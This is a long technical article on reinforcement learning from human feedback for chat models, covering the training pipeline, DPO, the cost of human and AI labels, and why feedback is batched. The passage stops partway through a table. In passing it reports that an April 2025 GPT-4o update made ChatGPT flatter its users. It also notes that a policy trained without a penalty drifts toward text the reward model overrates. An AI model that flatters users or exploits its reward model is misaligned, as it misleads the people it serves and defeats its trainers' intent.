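# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in dialogue: its cost, its delayed batches and the limits to real-time adaptation

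## How RLHF works and what real-time adaptation would require

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues used the method in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and work on text followed from 2019. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI said in its launch announcement it had trained this way. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as one part of post-training, the work that developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text from the web.

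Suppose a user asks a chatbot which laptop to buy, gets six paragraphs back and types "shorter, please". The next reply will probably be shorter, but it is less clear when, if ever, the remark could change the model so that the user need not repeat it tomorrow. Such remarks are common. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of them as renewed attempts with feedback, in which the user refines or clarifies the request or comments on the answer. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share was 83%.

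### The pipeline, step by step

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the rule that gives each possible token a probability. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In RLHF the policy is the language model being trained, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ given the model's weights $\theta$.

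Later work starts from the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

**Supervised fine-tuning.** A pretrained model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. To train GPT-3 to answer instead, researchers hired labellers to write example answers and trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting policy for the later stages of training.

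**Comparisons.** The labellers then ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four replies yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI's customers had written many of the prompts, but a team of about 40 contractors ranked the replies. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller may understand a prompt differently from the person who wrote it.

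**The reward model.** No one can rank every reply that the policy will produce in training, so a reward model stands in for the labellers. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, RLHF usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

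$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers the first reply, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

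Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. With $D$ for the set of comparisons, $y_w$ for the winning reply, $y_l$ for the losing one, $\phi$ for the reward model's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log\big(1 + e^{\,r_\phi(x,y_l) \,-\, r_\phi(x,y_w)}\big)\Big]$$

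The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the labeller's choice. It is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner two points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the loser two points above the winner. Training reduces this loss by pushing the two scores towards the right order. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training set 72% of the time and those of other labellers 70% of the time, close to the 73% rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

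**Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.** The policy now writes replies to fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring replies more probable. Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

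$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over replies that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

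The procedure worked well enough to become the norm. Labellers preferred the replies of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which also has 175 billion parameters, about 85% of the time. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3.

The user who asked about laptops has no part in this pipeline. Ouyang and colleagues describe the third stage as an environment that presents a prompt, takes a reply, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. The user's "Shorter, please" comes after the episode has ended. It can affect the weights only if someone turns it into training data, for instance a comparison in which a short answer beats the long one. Current pipelines seldom keep that much detail. *Feedback by Design* (2026) points out that they learn mostly from coarse signals, such as a choice between two whole responses or a thumbs-down,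 which in this case would not show that the user disliked the reply's length.

In principle, a model could learn from human feedback much sooner after receiving it. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, Sun (2023) describes RLHF as naturally an online problem, in which a person reacts to every response and the model learns from each reaction. Practitioners turn it into an offline problem, Sun says, because keeping people in the loop costs too much. Ouyang and colleagues also note that a developer can repeat the comparison and reinforcement learning stages indefinitely, though most of their own comparisons came from the supervised model and only some from later policies. Training recipes have since grown longer. Lambert counts five RLHF steps in the published account of Meta's Llama 2 and says today's leading models go through many more iterations, mixed with other kinds of training.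 One of these other kinds is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which needs no human judgement.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. It starts from a known fact about the objective above, namely that its best possible policy has an exact form: $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Turned around, the formula gives the score in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The constant is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible reply. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels, and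 the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the score implied by the policy, which is positive when the policy makes a reply more likely than the reference model does and negative when it makes it less likely. Training raises the probability of the winning reply relative to the losing one, with the largest updates for pairs that the policy currently scores in the wrong order. The developer no longer has to train a reward model or sample replies during training. But people still have to label a fixed set of comparisons beforehand, so DPO in this form shortens the computation but not the wait for data.

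### Weights and context

Training changes what a model writes by changing its weights. The other way is to change its context, meaning all the text in front of the model when it writes: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any notes the software has inserted. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write the policy as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$ to make the point that experience can enter through the weights $\theta$ or the context $c$.

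One set of weights usually serves everyone, and a change to it lasts until the next change. That makes the weights an awkward place for one person's taste. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users when it wrote, in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that "a single default can't capture every preference". Length is a good example. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 36% leaned towards concise replies and 50% towards expansive ones. Writing "shorter" into the shared weights would please the first group at the expense of the second. (A small set of added weights for each user, called an adapter, avoids the conflict but brings costs of its own.)

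Context affects a model's responses immediately and without training, but only within one conversation. It is lost when that conversation ends unless a program saves the text and reinserts it later. Space is limited, so old and new material must share it, and each added token requires more computation.

OpenAI used both routes, changing the prompt and changing the weights, in one week of April 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company introduced a new system prompt late on Sunday night to soften the behaviour, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took around 24 hours. The previous model's weights already existed, and training new ones would have taken longer.

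Studies disagree about how much context alone can achieve. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter model streams of related tasks in coding, databases, app use and simulated science, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. Keeping past attempts in context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it only slightly further, to 51.6%. With past attempts in context, the model often skipped inspecting and checking the current task, a problem the weight updates corrected. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by contrast, finds prompt-based methods insufficient in most of its settings, which include new domains, financial analysis and facts that change over time.

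Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, treat the context as "fast" weights and the parameters as "slow" ones, and got the best results by training both. This combination matched the peak of reinforcement learning alone in as little as a third of the training steps, and then passed it. A model first trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning alone, which puts everything into the weights, could then learn almost nothing of a second task, fact verification, while a model trained with the combined method kept most of its capacity to learn.

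These experiments mostly test skill at tasks with checkable answers. A request like "shorter, please" states the preference completely and requires no new skill, since the model can already write briefly. For such preferences, the case for relying on context is stronger than the disputed averages suggest. It is weaker when a user wants something the model does badly even when asked clearly.

### Four timescales

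A system can respond to the remark on four timescales, which differ in what has to change and in who feels the effect.

| Timescale | What changes | Who is affected | Usual wait | Does standard RLHF reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next reply | The conversation in context | That user, in that conversation | Seconds | No |
| Next session | Saved notes or settings, or a personal adapter | That user | Until the user returns | No |
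| Next model update | The shared weights, after more post-training | Everyone | Weeks to months | Yes, with feedback pooled |
| Next major release | A new model generation | Everyone | Months or longer | Yes, with feedback pooled |

The first row needs a qualification, because RLHF helps to explain why the model heeds the user's remark, even though it does not carry the remark into the next reply. Labellers found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 did. Earlier training on other people's judgements makes the model generally inclined to comply with requests such as this user's, which it reads from the context.

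To carry over to the next session, a user's preference has to be stored outside the model. Each ChatGPT account keeps its own chats, memory and settings, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 30 October 2026. A user can also choose a base style and tone from a menu, so the system doesn't have to infer them from feedback.

Dated entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* suggest roughly how long users wait for a model update. In 2026 they list changes to the style of the everyday chat model on 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May, which are 21, 13 and 73 days apart. OpenAI said the May update would bring "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". A user who typed "shorter, please" on 17 March would have waited ten weeks for a listed update aimed at long answers, with no sign that the request had contributed to it. User reactions can affect the weights through such updates,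 as in April 2025, when a GPT-4o update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, but the data were aggregated and everyone received the same result. Not every update involves training. OpenAI labelled a personality change of 22 January 2026 as an update to the system prompt, so it changed the model's context rather than its weights, even though it applied to all users of that model.

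Major releases used to be much rarer than updates, but the gap has narrowed. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship reasoning model on 9 July 2026. By 26 October it was rolling out GPT-6.1 Terra, according to *Versioonimärkmed*, the Estonian edition of its release notes. Releasing a new generation in under four months is fast for a developer, but too slow to help a user who wants a shorter answer the same day.

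Real-time adaptation is a change in the model's behaviour towards a user, caused by that user's own feedback, in time for the next reply or the next session. It covers the top two rows of the table and requires several things that the standard pipeline does not provide. The system has to recognise "shorter, please" as a comment on its last reply and link it to the user who made it. It then has to store the preference somewhere it can update within seconds or hours, and apply it only in the contexts where the user wants it. This last step is difficult because preferences can vary by topic. Jin and colleagues found users who wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and quick takeaways in daily advice. The reward function $r(x,y)$ takes the prompt and the reply as inputs, but not the user's identity.

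## What one round of RLHF costs

A round of RLHF is one cycle of collecting feedback, training on it, testing the result and releasing a new model. Its cost is one reason developers do not start a round each time a user asks for a shorter reply. For a small model, nearly all of the cost is people's time, and the labels can cost hundreds of times as much as a single training run. Larger models, longer replies and repeated experiments can close that gap.

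### The price of a comparison

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated the price of a label from published rates. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about 11 cents per 50 words. A comparison, made up of a Reddit post and two summaries, came to 304 words, so each label would cost about $0.67. They left out the cost of training annotators and the higher fees of experts.

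Comparisons in dialogue usually take longer to read. In the preference data that *Llama 2* (2023) describes, a conversation and its final reply averaged about 800 tokens, including 234 for the reply. A labeller comparing two such replies would read roughly 1,030 tokens, or 775 words, which costs $1.70 at Google's rate. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar figure by dividing the $60,000 or more that an earlier project had paid its crowd workers by the number of samples it collected. This gives $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, and the paper uses the lower figure. Lambert puts the 2026 price at around $1 or higher, and sometimes above $10 per prompt.

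Experts cost even more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers, some of them working through their firms' pro bono programmes, assessed legal work written by language models. The paper values their time at $48,500, based on $1,000 an hour for lawyers from the large firms and $125 for the rest. That comes to about $15.80 for each of 3,069 judgements, half of them comparisons and half scores against a rubric. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that having a person check a TikTok comment for hate speech cost only about 8 cents, but that task involves one short text and no comparison.

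Some of the labels a developer pays for will be unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", paid crowd workers $40.98 per 100 answers. Discarding many workers' answers raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable ones. Students recruited locally and with more care ended up costing less, at $68.75 per 100.

The table shows what 100,000 labels would cost at each price. The two AI prices come from calculations explained below.

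| Who labels | Price per label | 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, 2026 prices (Banerjee and colleagues) | $0.01–$0.02 | $1,000–$1,900 |
| AI judge, 2023 prices (Lee and colleagues) | $0.06 | $6,000 |
| Annotation service, short texts (Lee and colleagues) | $0.67 | $67,000 |
| Crowd workers (Banerjee and colleagues) | $1.30 | $130,000 |
| Costlier human labels (Lambert) | $10 | $1 million |
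| Lawyers (*JudgmentBench*) | $15.80 | $1.6 million |

Developers can get more comparisons out of each reading by asking for rankings. The 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT could yield anything from 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily in what they teach. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all together, a single pass over the data was enough to make the reward model overfit, meaning that it learned the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine replies are therefore worth less than 36 pairs from separate prompts. (Algorithms that pick more informative questions can also reduce the number of labels needed.)

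### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has a model with 8 billion parameters and buys 100,000 comparisons at $1.30 each. In *The Economics of Alignment*, Sarr (2025) estimates the cost of computing by counting about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token for training, and about two for running a model without training it. Sarr assumes that a GPU, the type of processor used, rents for $2.50 an hour and sustains 135.6 trillion operations a second, a rate inferred from the original training of Llama 2.

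The budget below applies that rule to conversations of 800 tokens. It assumes that the reinforcement learning stage runs 400 steps of PPO with 512 replies each, the top of the range that Meta used for Llama 2. Besides the policy, PPO trains a value model, which predicts a reply's score so that the algorithm can compare the actual score with the prediction. Training these two models takes 12 operations per parameter for each token, and running the reference, reward and value models takes another six. The estimate for generating replies assumes that generation takes 68% of the total time, a measurement discussed below.

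| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Users supply them, or labellers write them as they work | Included in labels |
| Labels | 100,000 at $1.30 | $130,000 |
| Quality control | From no rejected work to the rate in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | $0–$166,000 |
| Reward-model training | 16 GPU-hours | $40 |
| Generating replies | 105 GPU-hours | $260 |
| Scoring replies and training the policy | 48 GPU-hours | $120 |
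| Evaluation | 4,000 prompts, three raters each, at $1.30 | $15,600 |

The GPU time costs about $420, or 0.3% of the price of the labels. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the hardware runs as efficiently as in pretraining and the first attempt works. Lambert says developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs, which here would be $4,200 to $42,000. As a rough check, Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 GPU-hours for all their experiments on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with about 170 in the budget above.

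Prompts are cheap when users supply them, but they still need cleaning. OpenAI removed near-duplicates from its customers' prompts, kept at most 200 per customer and filtered out personal information. For Llama 2, annotators wrote each prompt before choosing between two replies, so Meta paid for the prompts and the comparisons together.

The evaluation line follows Meta's practice of having three people rate the replies to each of roughly 4,000 prompts. Meta used its reward models to choose among candidate versions and had people rate only the major ones. AI judges cost less per verdict, but developers use them much more often, and *SP^2DPO* (2026) warns that judge fees can dominate an experimental budget. According to Lambert, the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on its small version. A thousand evaluations of 4,000 verdicts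 each, at one cent per verdict, would cost $40,000.

### AI judges as a cheaper substitute

Labels dominate this budget, so replacing human labellers saves more than any improvement in training. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) does this by using an existing language model to choose the better of two replies. Lee and colleagues gave the model instructions like those given to human annotators, had it write out its reasoning, and then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". Because a reply's position often affects the model's choice, they repeated the question with the replies swapped and averaged the results. The smallest labelling model they tested chose the same position after the swap 56% of the time, and the largest 18%.

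With GPT-4 at 2023 prices, two such queries of 830 tokens in and 61 tokens out would have cost about 6 cents. By 2026, Banerjee and colleagues could produce a comparison for one or two cents, including the conversation, even though they ran their judge 32 times on each pair and took the majority verdict. The verdicts accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 they spent on 105,000 pairs about helpfulness. A single verdict per pair would have cut the total to about $50.

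AI labels can train a policy that people like about as much as one trained on human labels. In the helpful-dialogue experiment by Lee and colleagues, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the supervised baseline 63% of the time, compared with 64% for the policy trained on human feedback. When raters compared the two policies directly, the difference was not statistically significant. In the harmlessness experiment, raters judged 88% of replies harmless from the policy trained on AI feedback and 76% from the one trained on human feedback.

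The reward model trained on human labels was more accurate, however. It predicted held-out human choices in helpful dialogue 76.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the model trained on AI labels. Lee and colleagues point out that some of this gap is expected, because the human-labelled training data came from the same source as the test data. But the gap also suggests that AI labels can miss things about people's choices without lowering the average quality of the replies. This matters more for learning what particular users want than for building a generally good assistant.

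Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI-generated data at equal cost instead of equal quantity. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, on budgets from $100 to $1,000, plus a $13,000 budget for human data only. On helpfulness, most of the improvement from AI-generated data came within the first few hundred dollars, and then it levelled off. Human data gave better results only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never matched AI-generated data. These results are less convincing about quality than about cost, because another AI judge scored the replies and may share the preferences of the judge that labelled the training data. The researchers checked the scoring judge against two human annotators on 50 pairs per task, but the annotators agreed with each other on only 60% of the summary pairs.

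Human labels also vary in quality. One dataset in the same study contained preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. A forum comment's score depends on its humor and visibility as well as its helpfulness.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but a shared bias does not. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers that differed in formatting and chose the version with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) 57% of the time. Four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The sample is small, but a bias of that size in 100,000 labels would teach a model to produce bullet points for everyone, even users who ask for shorter answers.

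Developers can also have AI judges label most pairs and people label the difficult ones, as in research Lambert describes. If 10% of 100,000 pairs went to people at $10 each and the rest to an AI judge at one cent each, the labels would cost about $101,000, compared with $1 million for people alone. The savings depend on identifying the difficult pairs, and pooling the two kinds of data has not worked well. Banerjee and colleagues found that splitting a $13,000 budget between human and AI data did not beat the better of the two sources on its own, and Lee and colleagues saw no gain from adding AI labels to human ones. Neither experiment sent the hardest pairs to people, so neither tests the approach Lambert describes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human effort differently, by giving AI judges the guidelines written for human annotators and up to eight labelled examples.

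### Memory

Training needs far more memory than serving. A model's weights normally take 2 bytes per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB just to hold them. Standard training also stores a gradient for each parameter (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of each update (8 bytes together). The total is 16 bytes per trained parameter, or 128 GB for the same model.

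Classic PPO uses four models at once. It trains the policy and value models and keeps the reference and reward models frozen. If all four have 8 billion parameters, they take up 288 GB of memory.

| Use | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 288 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward | 160 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
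| Serving | None | Policy | 16 GB |

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that a model stores while it processes text, and any extra copies of the policy that generate replies. PPO would need at least six GPUs with 48 GB of memory each, before counting activations, while the weights for serving fit on one.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) saves 128 GB of memory by dropping the value model, but it requires more generation because it samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. DPO needs no value model, reward model or generation. By Sarr's method, DPO on the 100,000 comparisons above would take about 21 GPU-hours and cost $52. That is less than $400 cheaper than PPO, whereas the labels cost $130,000. DPO's main benefits are therefore that it needs fewer GPUs and simpler software.

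Another way to save memory is to use smaller reward and value models. Ouyang and colleagues paired their 175-billion-parameter policy with 6-billion-parameter versions of both, partly to save compute and partly because training was sometimes unstable with a larger reward model. By the same arithmetic, this cut total memory from 6,300 GB to about 3,260 GB.

### Why generation takes so long

A GPU can process all the tokens of a finished reply at once, but it has to generate a new reply one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Generation therefore takes more than 68.4% of RLHF training time, according to *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

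Uneven reply lengths add to the time a round takes. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million real conversations with chatbots, Wang and colleagues found that the median reply was 378 tokens, but one in 20 was longer than 1,373. A training step cannot finish until the last reply does, so towards the end most of the hardware is working on a handful of long replies. At one point, they measured one group of GPUs generating 24 replies at 1,453 tokens a second while another generated a single reply at 103. Moving five replies from the first group to the second raised the combined speed by 40%.

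Hardware also sits idle between stages, because policy updates have to wait for new replies and generation has to wait for the updated policy. *RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard to avoid. Giving each model its own GPUs leaves some of them idle during every stage, while models that share GPUs can run out of memory or lose time switching. Generating replies with an out-of-date policy would keep the hardware busy, but earlier research found that stale data can make the trained model worse.

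Some of the work is also redundant. When Wei and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model write four replies to each mathematics problem, about 22% of GPU time went on processing the same prompts again. Their system processes shared prompts once, groups replies it predicts will be similar in length and releases GPUs as soon as they become idle. In tests on mathematics, science and coding problems with models of up to 7 billion parameters, it ran up to 1.35 times as fast as a widely used alternative and cut costs by up to 44.8%.

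The value of such savings depends on the size of the run. In the budget above, generation, scoring and policy training cost $380, so even the full 44.8% would save only about $170. On a large model, the same inefficiencies can make a run impractical. While training Llama 2, Meta's engineers found that their way of splitting the model across GPUs made generation about 20 times slower, and they fixed this by gathering the weights on each machine before generating.

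### Does human data cost more than compute?

InstructGPT used 33,000 ranked prompts. A year later, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2, as well as 27,540 example answers. A PPO step on the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps lasted 18 to 37 hours.

Meta did not publish what the labels cost. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, repeats a newsletter's estimate of about $8 million, or $5.64 per comparison. Sarr assumes prices of only 30 to 67 cents per comparison, which puts a million comparisons at $300,000 to $670,000. The higher estimate is closer to what a developer might pay today, because Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor as small.

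Recent compute bills are easier to work out, at least for open models. Lambert quotes the developers of Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, on how they trained it. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. After the first release, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the two would cost $92,000 and $282,000. The longer run rewarded answers that a program could check, so these figures don't give the cost of RLHF alone, but they show that the compute for post-training a mid-sized model can approach the price of a small labelling contract.

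In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang argue that human data costs more than compute across the industry as a whole. They added up the estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI (about $870 million), Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They compared this with the total compute cost of training six leading models released that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the compute total.

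The revenue total includes everything the labelling companies sold, to any customer and for any purpose, so comparisons for RLHF are only part of it. The compute total covers only the final training runs of six models and, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge, leaves out failed runs, experiments and the cost of building data centres. The gap between the totals would disappear if experiments and failed runs brought the total compute cost to a little over three times that of the final runs. Lambert's multiplier for post-training is at least ten.

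Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend heavily on the assumed price of a label. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of compute on some 140,000 samples. They assume that each human-labelled sample would cost $100, so the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times the cost of the compute. At the crowd-worker price of $1.30, the same data would cost $182,000, well under half the cost of the compute. A price of $100 is reasonable for a hard problem with an expert's verified answer but much too high for a choice between two chat replies.

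The claim therefore holds for a small model trained on ordinary human comparisons, where labels cost hundreds of times as much as one run and several times as much as a run with extensive experiments. It remains unproven for the leading laboratories, because outsiders don't know what they spend on experiments or how much of their data budget goes to preferences.

### Costs that recur and costs that spread

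Some of the money pays for things that can be reused in later rounds: labelling guidelines, screening tests for labellers, training software, most of the training recipe, and the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Meta stopped collecting example answers once it had tens of thousands, after finding that the model's own answers were often as good as the ones people wrote.

Comparisons go out of date faster, because each round changes the model whose replies they compare. A reward model can quickly lose accuracy on replies from a newer policy, so Meta gathered new comparisons with the latest version of Llama 2 before each new round of tuning. It kept the old comparisons in the training mix, but they could not replace new ones. Each round also requires new generation, policy training and evaluation. Lambert notes that AI labels keep getting cheaper as models improve, while the cost of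 human labour stays roughly constant.

The cost per user does fall as the number of users grows, because one round serves everyone. The budget above comes to about $146,000, excluding rejected labels, or about 15 cents per user for a million users and $146 per user for a thousand.

In a round for one person, the user's own comparisons would cost the developer no wages, and DPO on 100 of them would take about five cents' worth of GPU time. But the training would occupy 144 GB of memory while it ran, and full retraining would produce another 16 GB of weights to store and load for that user alone. The new model would also be untested, and the human evaluation in the budget above would cost another $15,600.

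## Why feedback is pooled into batches and arrives late

Even if labels cost nothing, developers would have reasons to collect thousands of them before changing a model. By definition, RLHF requires only that a model learn from people's judgements of its behaviour, not that it learn from them in batches. Several earlier systems learned from each judgement within seconds or minutes.

### Systems that learned without long batches

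*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval. At each time step, the program checks for a new signal. If there is one, the program compares it with the signal it predicted and immediately corrects its model of the trainer. If there is none, it leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. It then takes the action it expects the trainer to like most. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) reports an earlier test in which a program trained this way cleared an average of more than 50 lines of Tetris by its third game.

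In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper that gave RLHF its modern form, Christiano, Leike and colleagues also collected feedback during training. While the policy practised, people compared one- to two-second video clips of its behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

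Dialogue systems have learned online too. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe *Cobot*, a chat agent that operated in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Any user could reward or punish Cobot with a typed command, and it treated hugs and spanks as weaker rewards and punishments. From May to October 2000, 254 users sent it 3,171 rewards and punishments, or about 12 each. Cobot kept a separate policy for each user and learned the preferences of those who expressed them clearly. But only a handful of users spent much time training it, and satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback.

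*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes a telephone system that recommended restaurants in Cambridge and updated its policy after every call. A reward model estimated whether each call had succeeded, and the system asked the caller for a rating only when that estimate was uncertain, so it needed about 150 ratings over 850 calls. The model also allowed for careless ratings. Between calls 500 and 850, callers reported success 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a version that treated every rating as correct.

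These systems had an easier task than a modern chatbot. Cobot chose among nine actions and the restaurant system among 20, and a bad update affected few people. Large commercial systems can also learn continuously, but the best-known example, ByteDance's Monolith, is a recommender. *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, an Interconnects newsletter post written soon after ChatGPT's launch, reports that most services still used their interaction data only in batches. It describes Monolith as an exception that trains on users' actions as they happen and regularly copies the new parameters to the servers that choose what people see.

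### Noisy judgements

The first reason to pool feedback is that one judgement is weak evidence. People comparing the same replies usually agree only 60–75% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. Agreement was higher, at close to 80%, among the people who checked 300 pairs of replies for *TaP* (2025), a method of generating preference data.

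Much of the disagreement concerns replies of similar quality. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* predicted the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they rated one reply significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they rated the difference negligible or were unsure.

A standard formula gives the number of comparisons needed to detect a preference. Let $p$ be the true chance that a person chooses the shorter of two replies. To distinguish $p$ from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real preference, requires about

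$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{4\,(p - 0.5)^2} = \frac{1.96}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

comparisons. The 1.96 on the left sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. (The 1.96 on the right is 2.8² divided by 4, and matches the other by coincidence.) Because the gap is squared, halving it quadruples the number of comparisons.

The table applies this formula to a user who sends 20 messages a day and rates 1% of the replies, which is one rating every five days. Both figures are assumptions. The table also counts every rating as a comparison of a short reply with a long one, which is generous.

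| True preference | Comparisons needed | Wait with one user | Wait with a million such users |
|---|---|---|---|
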